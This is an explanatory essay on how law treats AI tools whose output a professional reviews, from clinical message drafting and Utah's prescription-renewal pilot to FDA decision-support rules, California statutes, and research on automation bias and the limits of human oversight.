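# Regulating AI Tools Whose Output People Review: The Line Between Assistive and Autonomous Systems

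## What makes an AI tool assistive, and what is at stake in the label

The output of an assistive AI system has no effect until a person has reviewed and adopted it, while the output of an autonomous system takes effect without a person approving it case by case. The difference has become a legal question because a good deal of professional writing now starts with a language model, a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to produce new text. Doctors use these models to draft letters, lawyers to draft briefs, police officers to draft reports and programmers to draft code. All of this work should get what is usually called human review, in which a person examines the output before anyone uses it and has the power to change or reject it.

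Doctors' messages to patients are a useful example because there are many of them and the stakes run from trivial to serious. Patients wrote 153% more messages to their clinicians in 2025 than in 2020, according to *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026). Some health systems now use software that drafts the replies. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) describes a retrospective study in which clinicians with such a tool answered faster but did no less work after hours.

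### One model, four arrangements

Suppose a patient writes that her new blood-pressure tablets make her dizzy, and asks whether she can halve the dose. A clinic could use the same language model on the reply in four ways:

- (a) The doctor writes the reply and the model corrects the spelling.
- (b) The model drafts the reply, and the doctor edits it, approves it and sends it.
- (c) The model drafts the reply, and the software sends it after an hour unless the doctor objects.
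- (d) The model drafts the reply and the software sends it at once.

An engineer could move the clinic from (b) to (d) by changing a setting in the messaging software, without touching the model. So anyone who inspects only the model can't tell whether the tool is assistive. The word describes what the people and the software each do, in what order, and what happens if the doctor does nothing.

Steps (a) and (b) are assistive and step (d) is autonomous. Step (c) is easier to misclassify, but it is also autonomous because the reply goes out without the doctor's approval. She can stop the message, so a vendor could fairly say that a human remains in the loop. But her silence may mean that she read the draft and agreed with it, or that she was with another patient for the whole hour. In step (b), a doctor who clicks "approve" without reading the draft leaves the patient in the same position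 as in step (d). Her review is nominal, meaning that it exists on paper but does not examine the substance of the output.

The four steps differ in who starts the text, who approves it, and how much harm an error does. These can vary independently, so the steps don't form a single scale of risk.

Whether the doctor or the software starts a reply matters because a doctor who writes her own has to think about the question first, while a doctor who opens a draft reads an answer before forming her own. But a doctor can start a reply without approving what is sent. She could type "ok to halve, recheck in 2 wks" and let the software expand that into a full letter and send it without anyone reading or approving the final version.

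Harm depends mostly on the content of the message. If the spelling correction in step (a) changes hydralazine, a blood-pressure drug, to hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and the doctor misses it, the error could do far more harm than a step (d) message that gives the wrong room number for an appointment. Real drafting tools handle both clinical and scheduling messages. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of doctors' edits to such messages. Messages that interpreted clinical findings took the most time each, but scheduling edits took the most time in total because there were so many of them. A rule based only on the approval step would treat clinical and scheduling messages alike.

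Utah is testing a move from step (b) towards step (d). Under an agreement with the state, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presents the project as "autonomous AI", and the *JAMA Health Forum* article *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also calls it "autonomous". But the pilot's first phase is step (b), because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request.

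Doctors check less in the later phases. Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefit company, describes a second phase in which clinicians review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but only afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead gives a 10% sample for that phase, followed by random sampling in the third. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, described the first phase as having "doctors in the loop, but the AI is still doing all the work". The AI does the same work in every phase, so a label based on that work will miss the reduction in doctors' review.

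### Why a reviewer may miss an error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, distinguishes two resulting errors in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). In an error of commission, the clinician follows bad advice, for example by approving a draft with an instruction to halve a dose the dizzy patient needs in full. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because nothing prompted her, for example by not asking whether the patient has fallen because the draft left that question out.

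Language models add a difficulty of their own, the fluent error, which is a mistake in text that reads so well that nothing in the wording gives it away. A draft with the wrong dose can be as polite, grammatical and confident as a draft with the right one.

The catch rate is the share of errors in AI outputs that reviewers find and correct. It puts a number on what human review contributes. If a share *e* of drafts contains an error and reviewers have a catch rate *c*, the share of replies that reach patients with an error is

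*e* × (1 − *c*),

leaving aside any mistakes the doctor adds while editing. Take some invented figures: the model makes an error in 50 of 1,000 drafts, and doctors catch 60% of them. Under step (b), 20 faulty replies reach patients. Under step (d) all 50 do. Step (c) falls somewhere between, depending on how often the doctor looks in time. To compare the danger of two tools one would also have to weight each error by the harm it does, which is why 20 wrong doses can matter more than 50 wrong room numbers.

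The catch rate is hard to observe in ordinary use, so researchers usually need experiments with known errors to measure it. Agreement between doctors and software is much easier to count, but it doesn't measure how many errors the doctors catch. Fierce Healthcare reported that in the first five months of the Utah pilot, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. This is somewhat encouraging, but a physician with a strong automation bias would also agree most of the time. To measure the catch rate, someone would have to establish independently which renewals were wrong. The reviewing physicians were also Doctronic's own, and the state has since begun an independent review.

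### The American Medical Association's scale

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes American doctors use to report their services to insurers. Since 2021, a CPT appendix has sorted AI services on a scale of three classes: assistive, augmentative and autonomous. The panel that oversees the codes revised the definitions in May 2026, partly because applicants could not tell where assistive ended and augmentative began. It has so far accepted 43 codes classified this way, up from one in 2021, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

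AMA's *CPT Appendix S* classifies software by its output and the role that output plays in care. Assistive software provides clinically relevant data without deriving a score or classification or drawing a conclusion, and a physician has to interpret the result. Augmentative software produces something new, such as a risk score, that contributes to the patient's care, but it does not draw an independent conclusion. Autonomous software interprets the data without a physician's involvement at the time, and it has three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician accepts or rejects it. At Level II, physicians have a reasonable opportunity to cancel an action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts the action itself and continues unless a physician intervenes, and physicians review its performance over time.

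The AMA wrote these classes for billable services rather than for messages, but the reply about the dose fits them fairly well:

| Step | Who starts the text | Who approves it | Closest AMA class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Corrects spelling | Doctor | Doctor | None, since the output has no clinical use |
| (b) Drafts for approval | Model | Doctor | Autonomous, Level I |
| (c) Sends unless the doctor objects | Model | Nobody, though the doctor can object | Autonomous, Level II |
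| (d) Sends alone | Model | Nobody | Autonomous, Level III, if doctors monitor results |

Most vendors would call the tool in the second row assistive because a doctor approves every word, but it counts as autonomous on the AMA's scale once the draft contains a specific treatment recommendation. The AMA classifies software by how much of the clinical reasoning it has done, whereas people ordinarily call a tool assistive if a person has to act before anything happens. Both criteria are reasonable, but a reader who sees "assistive" in a statute, contract or advertisement has to find out which one its author meant.

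The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system covers machine-based systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy", without dividing them into fixed classes (quoted in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). The language model meets that definition at all four steps, so the definition alone cannot separate them. The Act also takes account of the arrangement around the model, because much depends in later provisions on the system's intended purpose, which includes the context and conditions of use that the provider sets out in its instructions and sales materials.

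### What the label can decide

Whether a tool counts as assistive can determine the legal requirements for approval before sale, disclosure to the people affected, and risk assessments, as well as rights to appeal and liability.

In American medicine, the label most clearly affects whether a tool needs approval before sale. Congress has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and one condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely primarily on it. A version of step (b) that shows its reasons could qualify if it also meets the other conditions. Step (d) gives a treatment recommendation directly to the patient, and the FDA treats software that does this as a device, though it chooses not to enforce the device rules against some low-risk products. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens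 the reins* (2026) reports that the agency's January 2026 revisions let more products reach the market without its prior review. Shroff (2026), in *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians*, reported that a federal programme called ADVOCATE selected teams in June 2026 to build what would be the first FDA-authorised autonomous AI agent for specialist heart care.

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health to include a disclaimer and tell them how to reach a human. The requirement does not apply if a licensed provider has "read and reviewed" the message, though the statute does not specify how carefully the provider must read it. The patient who asked about her tablets therefore gets no notice under step (b), but the clinic must give her one under step (d). Under step (c),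 it depends on whether the doctor opened the draft before the hour ran out. Messages about appointments and billing need no disclaimer under any of the steps.

Human review doesn't always exempt a tool from rules on risk assessment. California's SB 503, in force from January 2027, requires developers and clinics to look for and reduce foreseeable bias in software that "aids" clinical decisions, as Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* explains. The duty applies even when a doctor approves the tool's output, but it doesn't cover appointment booking, so the legislature here sorted tools by what they do.

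Rights to appeal often depend on whether a decision was fully automated. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can contest certain important decisions and ask for human intervention when the decision rests solely on automated processing, so involving a human decision-maker can take a case outside the rule. Similarly, California employers may not rely only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone, under a law listed in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

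Liability is the least settled of the five. If a doctor approves a bad draft, the developer may argue that her failure to correct it caused the harm. A California bill, AB 2575, would have limited that defence, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

In some cases the label determines whether a clinic may use the tool at all. AB 1979, which Newsom signed the same day, bars California clinics from letting AI independently perform work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Step (d) would probably be unlawful for the question about the dose but could be lawful for a reminder. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the bill's July version describes an exception for communication that involves no professional judgement.

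People disagree about how the law should treat tools labeled assistive. Some argue that rules should be lighter wherever a professional reviews every output, because, as the California Hospital Association wrote in *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), "AI tools are just that — tools". Others argue that review should not lead to lighter rules, because reviewers miss errors and, in the words of AB 1979's author, Mia Bonta, a human in the loop "is not a panacea". A third position is that the rules should depend on how much the output shapes the decision, whoever formally makes it. The EU and Colorado have each adopted a version of that test.

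## The case for lighter rules when a professional reviews every output

Supporters of lighter rules argue first that the professional who approves a draft is already responsible for it. A doctor owes her patient the same duty of care whether she typed a letter, dictated it or edited a model's version. If the letter is wrong, the patient can sue her and the licensing board can discipline her. On this view, a statute that also regulates the drafting software mostly duplicates protection the patient already has. The doctor is also better placed than anyone to catch a mistake in a particular letter, because she has the patient's chart open and the developer knows nothing about the patient.

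Some professionals don't want all of this role. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that provider groups were lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The two positions are partly compatible, since a doctor may be well placed to judge one letter but badly placed to judge how the software performs over a million of them. Her duties are therefore a fairly good reason for lighter rules on individual outputs, but a weaker reason to drop testing before sale.

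Supporters of lighter rules also ask what the tool replaces. Doctors make mistakes in the replies they write themselves, so it would be unfair to expect zero errors from a drafting tool. Suppose that a share *h* of unaided replies contains an error. With *e* for the share of faulty drafts and *c* for the catch rate, as before, patients receive fewer faulty replies with the tool when

*e* × (1 − *c*) < *h*, or equivalently *c* > 1 − *h*/*e*.

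Say the model makes an error in 5% of drafts. If doctors writing alone make an error in 3% of replies, they need to catch only a little over 40% of the model's errors for patients to come out ahead. If they make an error in 1% of replies, they need to catch over 80%. (These figures are invented, and the formula treats all errors as equally harmful.)

This comparison is the right one, but it doesn't quite justify lighter rules for reviewed tools. If the model errs less often than the doctor, patients gain even when she catches nothing, and the same reasoning would then favour letting the software send replies by itself. Applying the formula also requires measuring *e*, *c* and *h*, which takes the kind of testing that lighter rules tend to drop. The FDA suggested a similar comparison in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices. Digital Health Insights quotes the agency's suggestion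 that the question might be whether a device performs "as well as, or better than, a reference clinician". The FDA added that some uses might call for measuring the clinician and the device together. But that would be a way of testing regulated devices, so it doesn't support leaving reviewed tools untested.

Critics also worry that heavy rules make tools worse. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, was among those who feared that developers would deliberately limit what their products can do to avoid costly device regulation, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). When the FDA wanted software to offer doctors a list of options, the law firm Sidley objected in its *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022). It argued that if one diagnosis is by far the most probable, there could be "more harm than benefit in adding a list of unlikely options".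 Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner in January 2026, wanted the agency to "get out of the way" of decision-support tools that doctors find useful.

Gottlieb's own position is more moderate. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes his proposal that Congress write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres build and use themselves. He would still regulate these systems, but not as commercial devices.

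Finally, an exemption gives firms a reason to keep a person involved. If a clinic has the same legal duties whether a doctor approves each reply or the software sends it alone, the clinic saves money by dropping the doctor. An exemption for reviewed output offsets some of that saving. This argument is harder to dismiss than the others because it depends only on reviewers being better than nothing. Its weakness is that a clinic will look for the cheapest arrangement that qualifies. If a nominal two-second review earns the same exemption as a careful two-minute one, the clinic has no reason to pay for the careful one unless it fears a lawsuit.

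### The campaign for exemptions in state bills

Miller (2025) reported in *US states debate 'human in the loop' exemption in proposed AI legislation* that American technology companies and their lobbyists were asking state lawmakers to exempt AI systems with a "human in the loop", arguing that this would foster compliance and innovation. Consumer Reports (2025), a non-profit that tests products and lobbies for consumers, counted about 17 state bills that year on AI systems used in important decisions about people.

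The proposed exemptions were for systems that involve humans in their training, evaluation and operation. Depending on the drafting, they could cover far more than assistive systems. Developers of nearly every commercial language model pay people to rate outputs during training, and their staff evaluate the model before release, so even a model that sends messages without human review has involved humans in its training and evaluation. Involvement in operation could mean approving each output or just glancing at a dashboard once a day. A licensed reviewer's duties are an argument for exempting only systems where the reviewer approves each output.

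Consumer advocates and digital rights groups warned that the exemptions could help companies escape regulation. For example, a bill might give rejected job applicants an explanation and an appeal when software shapes the decision. Under a loosely worded exemption, applicants would lose both rights if a recruiter approved the software's ranking of 500 people in one go. They might never find out, because people are often unaware that AI played any part in a decision, as Consumer Reports' *CR joins allies in explaining what to know about Colorado's AI law* points out. The same page cites the organisation's May 2024 survey of more than 2,000 American adults, in which overwhelming majorities wanted explanations and a right to correct errors in AI-driven hiring. The survey is good evidence of demand for these rights, but weaker evidence against the industry's best case, in which a recruiter has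 read every application, because applicants might reasonably feel differently about that.

A legislator can also favour human review without favouring an exemption. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes a Washington law that requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. The insurer must provide this review, and doing so does not in itself exempt the insurer from other rules.

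### The exclusion for clinical decision-support software

Congress had already written a more careful version of the exemption, years before doctors had language models. The exclusion of some clinical decision-support software from the device rules dates from the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. To qualify, the software has to meet four criteria, which the FDA sets out in its guidance:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
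2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or published clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she need not rely primarily on them in deciding about a particular patient.

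The fourth criterion concerns human review. Congress set no accuracy standard for excluded software and relied on the professional to notice wrong recommendations, provided she has the means to do so. The FDA recommends that developers meet the criterion by stating who should use the software and for which patients, what information it needs, and how they built and validated it. It also recommends that the output show anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data.

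In one FDA example, a program lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. It names the practice guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match their criteria and flags missing data, so it is not a device. In another, a program ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It doesn't give the clinician the full study reports or identify the studies that best match her patient, so the FDA counts it as a device, even though she has time to think and chooses the treatment herself. The Cures Act exclusion therefore requires more than a person making the final decision, and in this respect it is much stricter than the exemptions that technology companies wanted from the states.

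Language models fit the fourth criterion awkwardly. A model can attach a clear explanation and real references to its advice, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached that advice. A doctor could still check the references if she opens them, and that may be all the review Congress had in mind. The guidance doesn't settle the matter. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA does not squarely address AI, including "AI-generated prescription renewals or referral letters". Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* raises a similar question about OpenEvidence, a tool that answers clinicians' medical questions. Users can ask it almost anything, including for one patient's diagnosis, so it's unclear which side of the line it falls on.

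### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance read the third criterion narrowly, treating software as a device if it gave the doctor a single specific answer rather than a list of options. Senator Bill Cassidy complained in 2024 that the guidance departed unacceptably from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. The agency defended its reading in January 2025, when it denied a petition against the guidance, but loosened several of the same positions a year later, as the National Law Review observed.

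Under the 2026 guidance, software that makes a single recommendation still fails the third criterion. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. One example is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another, which is very close to a drafting tool, turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary for the patient's report, including a specific diagnosis, for a professional to review, revise and finalise. If the same program also analysed the scan, the FDA would continue to regulate it.

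Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unclear why the FDA chose this route instead of reinterpreting the criterion. Developers get the same result either way, but the agency can withdraw its leniency later. The FDA also left "clinically appropriate" undefined. Hardian Health interprets the change as a small one, in which the agency still expects a list of the appropriate options but accepts that some lists have only one item.

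A draft reply might tell the patient whose blood-pressure tablets make her dizzy to halve the dose. Her doctor might also reasonably keep the dose and check her blood pressure first, or change the drug. Because the draft recommends only one of several appropriate options, the FDA's leniency probably wouldn't cover it. The software would have a better chance if it laid out the options and the evidence, and left the doctor to choose one and write more of the reply herself. This gives vendors some reason to build tools that leave more of the thinking to the doctor. But they might instead try to avoid the four criteria by calling the tool documentation software. Covington notes that the FDA has treated some functions that help with clinical documentation as administrative support, and that the boundary remains unclear.

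The FDA changed its reasoning about time-critical decisions more than the result. In 2022 it excluded urgent uses under the third criterion. It now deals with them under the fourth, because a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA can be lenient with a program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will regulate one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

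The new reasoning is better because it ties the rule to whether review can work. But the FDA considers the urgency of the decision and ignores the reviewer's workload. A doctor with 80 routine drafts to approve before she goes home also has little time for each one. In its examples of excluded software, the agency writes that the professional is "expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the basis of the recommendations. How much time she has depends on the clinic, and the guidance doesn't require anyone to check that it is enough.

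The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion. It writes that the bias grows in urgent situations because the user can't adequately consider other information. The agency also says it considers the level of automation when judging whether a professional can review a recommendation independently. In 2022 it had also argued that the bias was more likely with a single answer than with a list, as Sidley reported at the time. The 2026 passage on automation bias omits that point, even though the agency now tolerates more single answers.

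Industry lawyers have objected to the FDA considering automation bias at all. Sidley argued that Congress cannot have meant the bias to disqualify software, since all decision-support software involves automation. Congress did accept automation, but it also required that professionals be able to avoid relying primarily on the software, and it's hard to see why it would do that without some concern about over-reliance. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects more persuasively that the FDA supports its concern with only one paper, from a 2004 aeronautics conference. The agency should have cited more, but the lack of citations doesn't show that the problem is small. Later experiments have directly tested whether reviewers catch errors in AI output.

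The agency also relaxed its recommendations on what developers should disclose. Gonzalez and Newberger call the 2022 version virtually impossible to meet, and they welcome the new advice to summarise the software's general approach and avoid overloading the reader. A doctor is more likely to read a short explanation than a long one, but the short one may give her less to check. Gonzalez and Newberger also asked whether the FDA had "to some extent, prioritized innovation over patient safety".

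Congress based the fourth criterion on what the software is intended to do, so a developer can meet it by supplying the right information, whether or not doctors read it. The developer also makes the first judgement about whether its product qualifies. The FDA says developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases, but it does not require them to measure how often doctors catch errors. Under the Cures Act, the health secretary can bring a program back under the device rules, after notice and public comment, on finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But the secretary would need evidence of danger, and the exclusion does not require anyone to collect it.

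The gap matters more now that so many drafting tools rely on generative AI. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so the generative tools doctors already use reached them without device review of that technology. The August discussion paper may be the start of a different approach. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), it proposes to score risk on two axes. One runs from software that only informs, to software that directs action, to supervised action, and then to fully autonomous action. Human supervision would then affect a tool's score but would not automatically exempt the tool from the rules. The paper does not change policy, but Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA plans to draft guidance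 on generative AI over the coming year.

### California's AB 3030

Under California's AB 3030, a clinic can leave the AI disclaimer off a message once a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed it. Legislators added this exemption while considering the bill, according to the Medical Board of California (2024), and in the same round of amendments they limited the disclaimer to messages containing clinical information.

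The exemption is sensible. A disclaimer warns the patient that a professional may not have vouched for what she is reading. If her doctor has checked and approved the message, the warning is less useful and might make her distrust good advice. The requirement for a licensed or certified provider also fits the argument from professional duties, because a clinic can't avoid the disclaimer by having a receptionist review the messages. Physicians who break the rule face discipline against their licences, and clinics face fines and action against theirs, as ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers' AI-Generated Patient Communications* explains.

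The legislature assumed that a provider who reads a message will also check it. Unlike Congress, it did not require the software to show the basis for its advice. A doctor could read a well-written message, find nothing odd and approve it without opening the patient's chart, so an error in it could reach the patient. AB 3030 also does not require the clinic to keep a record of the review.

Enforcement would be difficult even in a flagrant case. A patient who receives a message without a disclaimer can't tell whether her doctor wrote it, studied the model's draft, skimmed it or never opened it, so she has little reason to complain. An investigator could ask for the messaging software's logs, if the clinic has kept them, and might find that the doctor had the draft open for four seconds. The logs would be much less useful if the draft was open for a minute, since the doctor could have spent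 that time checking the dose or answering the phone.

However, little depends on the assumption, because the exemption removes only a notice. The doctor's duty of care and any other rules that cover the software still apply. If doctors turn out to skim, California can require the disclaimer on every message at almost no cost to clinics. Correcting the same mistake in the federal exclusion would be much harder, because developers would have to seek clearance for products that hospitals already use.

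## The case against treating human review as a reason for lighter rules

People who oppose exemptions for reviewed tools usually want lawmakers to require human review of risky systems and keep the other safeguards as well. Washington's law on healthcare benefits, which requires a physician to review any algorithmic denial, takes this approach. So does the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems (those with a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring). The European Commission does not think that a person's involvement takes a system out of that category.

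Requiring human review and exempting reviewed tools from other rules may lead to the same review when all goes well, but the two approaches differ when the review fails. If a recruiter approves an AI tool's ranking without opening any applications, the law's other safeguards still apply under a review requirement, whereas an exemption may leave the rejected applicants with no other protection.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

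The most detailed version of the argument is about governments. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on how officials should use algorithms in decisions such as bail and welfare. He sorted them by what they require of the human:

- Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes "solely" by itself, as the GDPR does.
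- Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. Ten of these concern risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare.
- Seven require "meaningful" human input. None defines the term precisely, but they suggest that officials must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

Green argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight expected of them. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign off on them, and in high-stakes settings an official usually makes the final decision anyway. Discretion helps only if officials use it well. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk scores, frequently to detain people whose scores favored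 release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. So how often a reviewer agrees with an algorithm doesn't show whether the reviewer is improving the decisions.

The evidence on "meaningful" review is also discouraging. Automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. They chose significantly less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with a brief, easy explanation. This is a problem for the Cures Act exclusion, which relies on developers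 showing professionals the basis for each recommendation.

Green is more cautious about what better design could achieve, which he calls an open empirical question. He cites promising results from asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's, and an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

Unreliable review can also be much better than none. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, software that Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. It accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases that a person had reviewed.

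If the two groups of cases were alike, 93 of every 100 people the software flagged for review would have been innocent. To bring the share of false accusations down to 44%, reviewers who let all 7 genuine cases through would have had to clear all but five or six of the innocent people, a catch rate of about 94%. The real rate could be much lower, since the agency may have given its staff clearer cases. But even with such a high catch rate, nearly half of the remaining accusations were false, because the software flagged so many innocent people. Michigan later agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding, which would help, but the software also needed fixing.

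### Does review make bad tools acceptable?

Green also objects that oversight rules make flawed tools look safe, so agencies adopt them with less scrutiny. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of known concerns to accompany the score and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

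Green finds this circular. There is no reason to use the score unless it changes some sentences, and if it does, the court needed to ask whether it was accurate enough to do so. Austria's employment service likewise praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. A vendor of drafting software could also tell hospitals that its drafts save doctors time, and tell regulators that doctors check every word. Both claims could be true, but doctors save less time the more carefully they check.

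These examples show that officials use human review to defend questionable tools, but not that they would otherwise have rejected the tools. Some agencies might have used them with no review at all. Green adds that even perfect oversight would help to legitimise tools that are unjust at any level of accuracy. Critics see predictive policing this way. Green's point seems right for predictive policing, but it matters little for a letter about blood-pressure tablets, since few people think drafting the letter is unjust in itself.

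### Scores and drafts

Most of Green's evidence concerns scores and predictions, and there are good reasons to think drafts are easier to review. A judge who sees a high risk score can disagree only by making a different prediction. If she detains the defendant, nobody will find out whether he would have committed a crime if released. A doctor who reads in a draft note that her patient takes 10 mg of a drug can check the chart, and she can correct one sentence and keep the rest.

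The reasons for adopting the tools differ too. Agencies typically buy a predictive algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green, following the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, considers this nearly impossible. Clinics often buy drafting software because it writes faster, and the doctor may have far more information about the patient than the software has.

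But this reply works best for facts in the draft that the doctor can look up. It is much weaker for omissions, because she has no sentence to check, and it fails for judgements that the model has put into prose. "You can halve the dose" depends on a prediction about what will happen to the patient, and the doctor has to assess it much as a judge assesses a score. Green's evidence is therefore a fairly good guide to how doctors will handle treatment advice in a draft, but a poor guide to how they will handle appointment times.

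### What is the reviewer for?

Law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price criticize lawmakers for adding a human to algorithmic decisions without saying why. They take no collective view on whether humans or algorithms should make those decisions. Lawmakers usually assume that a person will supply whatever the machine lacks. The professors call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". In practice, the person may slow the machine down and add her own biases, while the machine's speed leaves her too little time to think.

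They identify nine roles that a human might play, which often overlap. In the clinic, the roles might look like this:

| Role | Purpose | What the doctor might do |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, and fit the output to the case | Notice that the dose is wrong for this patient |
| Resilience | Limit the harm when the system breaks down | Switch the tool off after a faulty update |
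| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Explain why the patient should keep taking the full dose |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected with respect | Consider the patient's question herself |
| Accountability | Give people someone to hold responsible | Answer to the licensing board |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risk | Put her name on the clinic's AI policy |
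| Friction | Slow the system down | Hold back a mass mailing until she has read it |
| Warm body | Protect human jobs | Keep her job |
| Interface | Help people to use the system | Translate vague symptoms into medical terms |

These roles require different things of the doctor. To correct errors, she needs the time and information to find them and the power to change the draft. To explain a decision, she needs to understand it, but not necessarily to be able to change it. To absorb the blame, she only has to be there. Formal power to change a decision may not be enough to correct errors. In Poland, advisers at job centres could override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some local managers discouraged them from doing so or forbade it, according to the EDPS.

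California's AB 3030 drops its AI disclaimer requirement once a provider has "read and reviewed" a message, but the text doesn't make clear what the review is for. If the legislature wanted providers to correct errors, the state should find out how many they catch. If it wanted a responsible person behind each message, a signature might be enough. A clinic can choose whichever reading costs less to follow. Crootof and colleagues add that professionals may say they are worried about errors when they want to protect their jobs, which can distract lawmakers from demanding better software instead.

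A doctor who answers for a letter has a reason to correct it, but fear of discipline doesn't give her more time to do so. The objection that the law needn't separate the roles so neatly is therefore only partly right. Crootof and colleagues also leave room for lighter rules where a firm gives a well-defended account of what its reviewer does. The firm could earn a safe harbour, meaning that regulators would scrutinise its system less. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes the related argument that the law should recognise that some review arrangements work better than others.

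American railway regulation shows how rules could cover the person and the machine together. Designers of systems that stop trains automatically must limit how much information the operator has to process, warn her early enough to act, and keep her from relying too much on the machine. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so they can check them later. Crootof and colleagues accept that such costly rules may be less justified where failures don't threaten lives. It could be reasonable to require something similar when clinics use AI for drug doses, but not for room numbers.

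### Faults that a reviewer can't repair

In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider (2024) looks instead at the developers who choose the training data, test the model and build the system around it. She argues that if they do this badly, a person who sees the output can't make up for it. For example, if a vendor never connects its drafting tool to patients' laboratory results, drafts about blood-pressure tablets will ignore kidney function. Each doctor will then have to notice the omission in each letter, although the vendor could fix it once for everyone.

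Tschider also thinks that relying on reviewers lowers standards. If we knew that no human would be available, she writes, "we would likely expect better design from AI creators". This is plausible, though she infers the effect rather than measuring it. Doctors may abandon a tool that keeps making mistakes, which gives vendors a commercial reason to fix the mistakes doctors notice, but less reason to fix the ones they miss.

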